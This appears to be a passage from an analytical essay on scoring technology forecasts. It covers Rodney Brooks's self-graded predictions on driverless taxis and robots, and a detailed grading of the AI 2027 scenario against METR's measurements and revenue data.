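Brooks is unusual among critics because he made dated forecasts and has graded them in public every year. He once directed MIT's AI laboratory, and a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. On January 1, 2018, he posted predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He gave each one a "no earlier than" year, a "by" year, or both, or marked it "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He promised to review them every January until 2050.

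Brooks's long-term record looks good next to those of the people he was answering. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions by car and technology executives, mostly about full self-driving. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. He thinks his own predictions held up well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic.

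Critics object that "no earlier than" predictions are easy, since they can't fail once the year has passed. In a Hacker News discussion, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one commenter pointed out that "flying cars no earlier than 2025" would still count as correct if they arrived in 2060. Another replied that the predictions were bold in context, because influential people were promising the opposite. That defence is fair for driverless taxis, which many executives expected within a few years.

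A forecaster's claim to have been right is weaker when nobody was working on the technology in question. Brooks had predicted that freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars would come no earlier than 2021, and garages where cars park themselves no earlier than 2023. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) asked whether he deserved credit for such predictions when nobody was working on either idea. He changed his grade for the lanes to "too optimistic", although his literal prediction had come true.

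### Are driverless taxis here?

The biggest dispute is over Brooks's prediction that no driverless taxi service with "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points would operate in a major US city before 2032, even in a restricted area. In January 2025, he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he didn't accept that the prediction had failed, because people help the cars remotely.

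Brooks created a category called "hemming and hawing" for outcomes that look like the prediction but come about in a different way from what everyone expected. In summer 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he gave Waymo as his first example and said he wanted to claim accuracy in these cases.

The verdict depends on which of his own statements an evaluator uses.

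| What "driverless taxi" requires | Where Brooks said it | Does Waymo qualify? | "No earlier than 2032" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the front seats | 2026, for a different prediction | Yes, by 2024 | False |
| Nobody driving, in the car or remotely | January 2019 | Probably, since remote staff give advice but don't steer | Probably false |
| Nobody "in the loop" at a company office | January 2022 | No | Still standing |
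| Any pick-up and drop-off point | 2018 | Not fully, since Waymo chooses some of the stops | Arguable |
| A viable, sustainable business | 2018 | Unclear without Waymo's accounts | Open |

Brooks has good reasons to care about remote help. Driverless taxis were supposed to save the cost of a driver, but remote staff also have to be paid. Relying on them can also cause delays. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent so many confirmation requests to remote staff that replies slowed down and stationary cars added to the congestion.

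A commenter on Hacker News disputed the economic argument, arguing that factories benefited from automation without eliminating the operator, because one person could run eight machines. The relevant figure is therefore how often a car needs help. Brooks reported in 2025 that cars needed help every one to two miles, while critics guessed 100 miles or more.

In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a later thread started by calvinfo, one critic accused Brooks of "pretty heavy handed rules lawyering" and thought California's figures could settle this, citing about 10,000 miles between "disengagements" for Waymo in 2024. Another commenter replied that a disengagement is a return to full manual control, so remote advice doesn't count as one. The critic agreed that a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would not be fully autonomous. The two might not have disagreed if they had known how often Waymo's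 cars receive remote help.

Brooks's defence does only moderately well on the four tests. He had excluded remote operation well before Waymo's San Francisco service took off, and his rivals had promised cars that needed no such help. But he has never said how much remote help he would allow. One critic complained that he could claim to be right until Waymo disconnected its cars from the internet. He also hasn't counted the 2032 date as a miss on the plainest reading of his forecast, which requires only that passengers can order a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat.

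Brooks also relaxed the rule selectively. In another 2018 prediction, he said that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In 2026 he decided that services with remote helpers would count towards the 50. This made the prediction easier to refute, but Waymo operated in only five cities at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten by the end of 2026, so the prediction was safe under either rule. He kept the strict rule for the 2032 prediction, which would have failed without it.

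### Grading before the date

The 50-city forecast was one of seven that Brooks graded in summer 2026, six to 18 months before their dates. Another was that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so waiting until December was very unlikely to change the result. Two more were about a robot that would physically help elderly people with several tasks and a robot that would carry parcels from a van into a house. He had dated both "no earlier than 2028" and had seen no convincing demonstration of either.

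These verdicts are probably right, but an early verdict is a new forecast. Brooks could have written "98% likely to hold" and waited until the original date to settle the question. His space predictions show how quickly the outlook can change. At the start of 2026, he saw a small chance that tourists would be taking suborbital flights more than once a week by the end of the year. That same month, one of the two companies in the business paused its flights for two years.

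He also describes that result inconsistently. He first calls it one of two predictions now guaranteed to be correct, but he had predicted frequent flights *by* 2026, and they won't happen by then. Further down, he says he was too optimistic. It looks like an honest slip, and an outside judge would probably have caught it.

In 2018, Brooks predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around "just about any US home" before 2026. In January 2026 he said the prediction had held, excluding small four-legged robots because he considered them unsafe around children and unable to do anything useful. A critic objected that neither condition was in the original prediction. Another commenter defended Brooks's verdict by arguing that such robots charge through clutter instead of navigating around it. That argument is better than Brooks's because it relies on his original wording.

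### The "next big thing"

Brooks also predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. In January 2024 he said that large language models were that next big thing. The key paper, which introduced the transformer, dates from June 2017. He admits he was lucky with the year and had no idea it would be language models.

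His critics reply that language models *are* deep learning. Two of Brooks's earlier statements bear on this, and they support opposite conclusions. In 2018 a commenter named Yann told him that deep learning was not going away. Brooks answered that he meant the hype. He expected the bubble around deep learning to burst and AI to get a new "poster child" that graduate school applicants would mention more often. On that reading he was at least half right, because language models did become the new poster child, though they are built from deep learning and made it more important than ever.

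But in January 2022 he wrote that the candidates, including transformers, all seemed to be derivatives of deep learning. He would "probably have to give" himself "a bad grade" if nothing else came along. Language models are built on transformers, so by that standard they don't count.

So he correctly forecast what would attract attention, but his mechanism forecast hasn't come true. It still can if something that isn't a derivative of deep learning wins general agreement by the end of 2027. Crediting him for the mechanism now would reward him for a claim he had rejected himself two years before the verdict.

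### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

Sometimes a forecast fails because people believed it. A warning of an attack can lead to the precautions that prevent it. Other forecasts help make themselves true. A prediction of rapid progress, for example, can attract investment that speeds progress up. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, the number of training posts would have fallen whether or not the software worked, and an evaluator counting posts would have recorded his forecast as a success.

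Brooks thinks something like this happened with cars. In the 1990s, governments and companies were working on smart roads that would guide vehicles. He argues that the promise of cars that could drive themselves anywhere made such roads seem unnecessary, so the work stopped. If he is right, the executives' forecasts helped prevent the dedicated lanes that he had forecast. This is plausible, but nobody can observe the roads that would otherwise exist. Brooks also wanted his predictions to change behaviour by slowing what he saw as irrational expectations. If investors had listened, his late dates would have been more likely to hold.

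This influence creates a problem for scoring as well. Suppose an accident has a 40% chance of happening if nobody acts on a warning and a 10% chance if people do, and that the chance of their acting equals the published probability, *p*. The chance of the accident is then

0.4(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p* = 0.4 − 0.3*p*

Suppose publishing a forecast of *p* changes the chance of the event to 0.4 − 0.3*p*. A forecaster who publishes 40% then reduces the chance to 28%. Only a forecast of about 31% matches the chance it produces. But publishing 34% gives the best expected Brier score, even though it makes the true chance 30%, because the Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecaster can't affect the outcome.

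Most forecasters have too little influence to affect the outcomes they predict, but heads of AI companies are an exception. Dario Amodei could affect how much of Anthropic's code AI wrote, which is another reason to check his 90% forecast against the whole industry. For warnings, the evaluator can ask for two conditional forecasts, one if people act and one if they don't, and score whichever applies. The evaluator then has to define what counts as acting.

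### A procedure for disputed outcomes

Several of Brooks's critics wanted him to put his predictions on a platform such as Metaculus or Manifold, where he wouldn't grade them himself. That works for new forecasts, but for old ones an evaluator can do the following.

1. Collect the original wording and every clarification that the forecaster published before the outcome, with dates.
2. Find a judge whom both the forecaster and the critics accept, and hide the forecaster's name if possible.
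3. Ask the judge for a verdict on the original wording, with "unclear" as an option.
4. Let the forecaster propose a revised wording, and have the judge apply it to every prediction it fits, including those of rivals.
5. Publish both verdicts, with the judge's reasons and the date of the revision.

Opponents who agree on little else can often agree on a test. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner thought reasonable people should be able to agree on fair tests of competing ideas about forecasting.

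For Brooks, the two sets of verdicts might look like this.

| Prediction | Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with any pick-up point, no earlier than 2032 | Unclear, because it doesn't mention remote help | False, if remote helpers are allowed |
| Driverless taxis in 50 cities, no earlier than 2028 | Almost certain to hold | Almost certain to hold, with remote helpers allowed |
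| Demonstration of a robot that can get around most homes, no earlier than 2026 | Unclear, because it doesn't exclude four-legged robots | True, if the robot must be useful and safe around children |
| "Next big thing" beyond deep learning, 2023 to 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 | True, if a new focus of hype is enough |

Only the original verdict should count towards the score for the 2018 forecast. The revised wording is a new forecast, which starts on the day the forecaster writes it. An evaluator who reads "no earlier than 2032" as a 5% chance of an earlier arrival would give a Brier score of 0.90 if the judge decides that Waymo's service qualifies. If the judge decides that it doesn't, there is no score until a service qualifies or 2032 begins.

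## A worked evaluation: the AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025, and have since graded it in public several times. This grading and the scenario's many dated numerical predictions make it a good subject for the whole procedure. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own programming early in 2027, uses the result to speed up its research, and has a superintelligent AI by the end of the year.

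### The story and its authors' own dates

A story with hundreds of details is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, described a trade-off between being specific and being right. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thought specific ones were worth making even when each was unlikely. The authors' probabilities for different dates are a separate forecast and need their own score.

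The dates in the scenario were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, his median for AGI was 2028. Lifland's median was 2030 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which worked on the timeline forecast behind the scenario, had a median of 2032. If no superhuman coder exists at the end of 2027, the scenario's date will be wrong, but the 2030 and 2032 medians will still be years away.

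| Kind | Claim in the scenario or its supporting forecasts | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs | Mid-2025 |
| Timeline | AI has an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks | End of 2026 |
| Timeline | OpenBrain has superhuman coders | March 2027 |
| Timeline | OpenBrain has superintelligence | End of 2027 |
| Mechanism | Training a model to code and browse also makes it a good hacker | Late 2025 |
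| Mechanism | AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 |
| Adoption | Personal-assistant agents struggle to find wide use, while coding agents begin to change programming | Mid-2025 |
| Adoption | The leading company has annualized revenue of $18 billion, then $55 billion | End of 2025, then 2026 |
| Adoption | The leading company is worth $500 billion, then $2.5 trillion | June 2025, then 2026 |

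Valuation fits the adoption column only loosely, because a high valuation is itself partly a forecast. Investors pay for what they expect a company to earn later.

### The February 2026 grading

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a *pace multiplier*. A multiplier of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. When reality eventually reaches a level in the story, the simplest version of the calculation is

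pace = time the scenario took to reach the level ÷ time reality took

AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so progress was roughly 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, of the predicted pace. When a measure hasn't reached the predicted level by the deadline, an evaluator can divide the actual gain by the predicted gain instead. On SWE-bench Verified, AI 2027 predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 0.19.

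The authors estimated that overall progress on their numerical predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. When they averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, they got between 58% and 66%. Combining the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The difference comes mostly from computing power, which accounted for seven of the 15 predictions and was largely on pace. Suppose those seven have a pace of 1 and the other eight, in four categories, have a pace of 0.55. The average over predictions is (7 + 8 × 0.55) ÷ 15, or 76%. The average over the five categories is (1 + 4 × 0.55) ÷ 5, or 64%. The authors prefer the category average because they are mainly unsure what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and they can measure abilities directly. That is a fair reason, but the category average isn't right for every purpose,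 so an evaluator should report both.

Time horizons gave two results because the published graph contained an error. The pace was 0.66 against the curve on that graph and 1.04 against a central curve from the April 2025 model, chosen from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The 0.66 should count as the score for the published forecast, since readers saw that curve, while the 1.04 tests the model behind it.

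Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against the predicted $18 billion, a ratio error of 0.11. The speed-up of AI research was well behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting point. AI 2027 came out before METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. Its authors later decided that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the beginning of that year.

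Revising the starting estimate can make a pace almost meaningless. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes research 1.2 times as fast today and predicts 1.4 times in a year. A year later, better evidence shows that it went from 1.05 to 1.2. The gain was three quarters of the one predicted, but the first formula gives a pace of zero because the speedup has only just reached the original starting estimate. One author said in a reply to a reader that the item was "arguably" graded too harshly for this reason. The score should still show that the original estimate was wrong.

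Second Thoughts objected that the speed-up was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted by then, and that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. As fractions of the predicted pace, the February results for the two timeline items were 0.19 and, for time horizons, either 0.66 (on the faulty graph) or 1.04. The main mechanism item was at 0.17, and revenue and valuation were at about 1.1 and 0.33. The objection to the average is a good one, because only the time-horizon figure from the faulty graph was close to 65%.

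### Grading the parts without numbers

The authors judged that most of their descriptive predictions were on pace. Some were easy, and they admit this about the passage on companies writing rules for their models' behaviour, which companies were already doing when the scenario was published. The scenario clearly overstated the gap between companies. It put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but the authors think the leading US company was at most two months ahead.

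FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) finds many parallels between the scenario and the news, but says they are hard to turn into a measure of accuracy. The scenario's claim about hacking is among the best of these parallels. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and said this ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. That supports the mechanism proposed in the scenario, though programming skill was always likely to carry over to hacking.

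Another parallel is much looser. In the story, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions inside OpenBrain in May 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the US government's February 2026 decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a federal judge blocked. Both events involve politics and safety, but a forecasting question about such people losing their positions inside an AI company would not resolve "yes" because of the government's decision.

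*Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent check written six months after the scenario's publication, found that on October 3 an agent built on GPT-5 had passed the level of computer use the scenario predicted for August 2025. If the deadline was the end of August, five months of predicted progress took six months, a pace of 0.83 times the scenario's.

### From "65% of the pace" to a new date

The authors turn a pace into a date by stretching the story from its publication date, early April 2025, or 2025.25:

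new date = 2025.25 + (date in the scenario − 2025.25) ÷ pace

They use the start of 2027 for the "automated coder", which is slightly weaker than a superhuman coder, and the end of 2027 for superintelligence.

| Pace | Automated coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

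The choice between averages therefore moves the first date by up to 11 months and the second by about 18. These figures do not include any error from the method of stretching the story.

There are good reasons to doubt the stretched date. The calculation assumes that reality will keep the same pace, but the scenario's main idea is that AI accelerates progress. It also assumes that the scenario is right about what each level of progress leads to. AI could reach every benchmark score in the scenario and still be unable to replace a company's engineers. The stretched date would then be too early, however accurately the pace was measured. The formula also gives no range of possible dates. After a correction for one problem, an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, the period between automated coding and superintelligence moved from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030.

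They didn't simply adopt those dates. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

The authors graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put the pace of events at 70–90% of the scenario's. If the average pace was 65% up to the end of 2025 and 75% up to mid-August 2026, events covered 0.49 years of the scenario in the first nine months and 1.03 years in the first 16 and a half months, which implies a pace of about 87% between the two gradings. But the authors had also dropped some items, including the SWE-bench forecast that had failed badly, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in items.

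That grading also included new misses. AI Futures Project calls public interest in AI its biggest error, although it wonders whether it picked the wrong survey question. In the scenario, by mid-2026 China's government has brought the country's AI companies together and prioritized getting computing power, but the project saw no sign of this. It had also expected the leading company to have better security than Anthropic or OpenAI had.

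### How the authors' forecasts moved

The medians for an automated coder moved closer in 2026. FutureSearch's medians are for the slightly stronger superhuman coder.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | 2031 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | |

In April, AI Futures Project gave faster growth in METR's time horizons as one reason for the change in the median. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. The first change comes from a measurement and the second from his judgement of how hard the job is, but readers can't tell them apart from the median alone.

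In August, the group added a simple model based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. It assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21 months

which gives May 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would give November 2027. METR (2026) had criticised one of Anthropic's staff surveys in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, so that input is weak.

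Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave similar dates. The methods are less independent than they look, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but may have leaned toward its existing views without noticing. It also says Lifland had already seen the simple model's output.

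The August forecasts are hard to refute in the near term. Lifland and colleagues gave 10% and 90% dates for each author, which are January 2027 and April 2030 for Kokotajlo, and June 2027 and October 2070 for Lifland. If no automated coder exists at the end of 2026, Kokotajlo's log score (lower is better) will be at most about 0.11, because he gave that outcome a probability of at least about 90%. The definition of an automated coder is also hard to test, because it depends on what a company *would* rather give up, a choice nobody will see a company make.

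From August, all the forecasts are also conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The group says only some of its members had assumed this earlier. The condition may matter, because Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary slowdown and several rivals have supported him. If the companies slow down a little, a forecaster whose date has passed could say that the forecast no longer applies. The group should say now how large a slowdown would void a forecast.

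### METR's measurement of the mechanism

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research came in November 2026, after METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

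Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of the scenario. This item had been the furthest behind in February.

Part of this reversal comes from a change of measure. The earlier grades relied on estimates of how much AI speeds up research work, while METR's figure is based on how fast the finished models improve. The scenario's 1.9 also covers only software research, while overall progress depends on computing power too. If software research used to provide half of all progress and AI has sped up only that half, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires software research to run 2.4 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). If software research provided nearly all progress, its speed-up would be close to 1.7, slightly below the 1.9 that the scenario projects for the end of December.

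The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than they would with a normal published measurement.

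This uncertainty affects the score of the one probability the authors had given. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. If the speed-up did reach 1.7, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92 and a log score above 3.2. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3. If 80% of the acceleration is attributed to AI, on a logarithmic scale, METR's central figure of 2 gives an AI-driven speed-up of 2^0.8, or 1.74. The lower figure of 1.3 gives 1.23, and the model's Brier score would then be below 0.002.

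The same evidence bears on a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company says it will meet when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the best earlier rate. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already met it.

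After METR's report, the November update unanimously forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Mowshowitz, who is less confident in 2027, complains that many people are only now making changes they should have made months ago.

### The numbers for the end of 2026

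In December 2026, the timeline column looks weaker than the mechanism column. The central curve from the April 2025 model reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of the year. METR's November results show a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours for public models. In May, the best model's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the 80% horizon is now about five hours, four and a half doublings short of 120 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a delay of about 16 months.

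Actual progress matched this same curve in February, with a pace of 1.04. The curve bends upward, so a forecast can be accurate in the early, flatter part and far off within a year. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks and the companies have stronger unreleased models. Even so, the prediction will almost certainly fail for public models.

Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, has exceeded the scenario's forecast of $55 billion a year for OpenBrain. Mowshowitz's *AI #190* gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, and the company's own annualized figure is $81 billion. The ratio errors are 0.20 and 0.39, respectively. In February, the scenario's authors compared OpenBrain with OpenAI, whose annualized revenue of about $50 billion is slightly below the forecast. It is better to compare OpenBrain with whichever company is leading, because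 the authors invented it to avoid singling out a real one.

*AI 2027*'s revenue forecast required only threefold growth, from $18 billion to $55 billion. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 it covers. The $2.5 trillion valuation forecast is still unresolved. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, but the filing had no share price when Mowshowitz's *AI #192* appeared in October.

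### Fast progress with slow effects

*AI as Normal Technology* came out twelve days after AI 2027, and people often treat the two as opposite forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades. They say their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because people and organisations still have to build products and change how they work. Superhuman coders in March 2027 would confirm an important part of AI 2027 without refuting Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast.

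So a disappointing new model is not evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. When GPT-5 let many people down in August 2025, some moved toward their view. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these readers may have misunderstood it. The thesis is about the delay between a capability and its effects, so a weak model is about as likely if they are right as if they are wrong, which means the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The GPT-5 release fits equally well with the view that AI will improve slowly but spread very fast.

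| Observation | AI 2027's dates | AI 2027's mechanism | Slow effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company's new model disappoints | Weakly against | Weakly against | No bearing |
| AI doubles the pace of research at several companies | For | Strongly for | Little bearing |
| No superhuman coder by the end of 2027 | Strongly against | Weakly against | No bearing |
| AI can do most office work, and productivity barely changes for ten years | No bearing | No bearing | Strongly for |
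| AI can do most office work, and most industries reorganise within three years | No bearing | No bearing | Strongly against |

The second row has "little bearing" instead of none because Narayanan and Kapoor also expected automation to play a gradually larger role in AI research, without a sudden moment of self-improvement. METR's finding that Anthropic's staff still use AI mostly as an assistant fits that expectation, though a doubling of the pace within a year fits it less well.

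Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis has the opposite weakness from AI 2027. The guide describes it as a framework for cause and effect, "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. Such a weak claim is hard to refute. They attached no probabilities to it, and a claim about decades can look right for years because little time has passed. Suppose they gave a 3% chance that US labour productivity will grow by more than 5% in either 2028 or 2029, and AI 2027 gave 30%. Growth that fast in either year would favour AI 2027 by 10 to 1, while slower growth in both years would favour Narayanan and Kapoor by only 1.4 to 1.

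Early adoption doesn't separate the two sides much either. AI 2027's authors also expected personal-assistant agents to struggle in 2025, and they did.

### Can AI forecast better than people?

Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction that could fail soon, though they gave no deadline. They think humans already perform some tasks nearly as well as chance allows. One of these tasks is forecasting geopolitical events, where they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools.

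By mid-2026, AI systems could forecast nearly as well as the best people. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about 50 questions described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, estimated that on another Metaculus scale, where higher is better, the best AI systems scored about 31 in July and the best professionals 36. If AI kept gaining 0.9 points a month, it would draw level around the end of 2026.

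A tie would not refute the prediction, since "meaningfully outperform" requires a clear lead. Alexander, who usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, concedes that he has found no decisive argument against them here. If the same trend continued until July 2027, AI would score about 42, six points above the professionals, which would be strong evidence against the prediction. If AI's score levelled off near 36, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a ceiling. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander sees room for further gains of the normal size but does not expect extraordinary ones.

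The choice of questions will affect the verdict. One AI system has already beaten every human in a contest about financial markets, but the prediction was about events such as elections. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* similarly complains that some of ForecastBench's questions about "real-world events" are about which footballer will score more goals or whether a month will be the warmest on record. Past data help a lot with those questions. A fair test would use only new geopolitical questions, compare AI with a team of professionals, and set the size of a "meaningful" lead beforehand. It would also need rules on which tools the team may use, since a team that can consult the best AI forecaster should rarely do much worse than that forecaster.

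Their second prediction of this kind is that AI won't meaningfully outperform people at persuading others to act against their own interests. There is no good test of this yet. In one study, the largest sacrifice was donating a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do without any persuasion.

### The scorecard in December 2026

The rows separate the scenario from its authors' probabilities, and "open" marks what nobody can score yet.

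| | Timeline | Mechanism | Adoption and effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: held up | Computer-use level for August 2025, about a month late | Hacking skill came from general gains in coding and reasoning | 2025 revenue ($20 billion against $18 billion); 2026 revenue (at least $67 billion against $55 billion); weak start for personal-assistant agents |
| AI 2027: missed | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 (74.5%); a three-week 80% horizon by the end of 2026, almost certainly | Research speed-up at the end of 2025 | $500 billion valuation in June 2025 (four months late); public interest in AI |
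| AI 2027: open | Superhuman coder in March 2027; superintelligence by the end of 2027 | 1.9-fold faster software research by December 31, 2026; whether the speed-up keeps growing | $2.5 trillion valuation |
| The authors' probabilities | Kokotajlo's August forecast for an automated coder: log score of at most 0.11 if none exists by December 31 | Under 4% for a 1.7-fold speed-up: Brier score above 0.92 if METR's central estimate is right, below 0.002 if the true figure is lower than 1.7 | No score, because they gave no probabilities for the revenue and valuation figures |
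| *AI as Normal Technology* | AI won't clearly beat trained people at geopolitical forecasting: still standing in mid-2026, with no deadline | Gradual automation of AI research: open, and too vague to score | Effects take decades: open; persuasion against self-interest: no suitable test |
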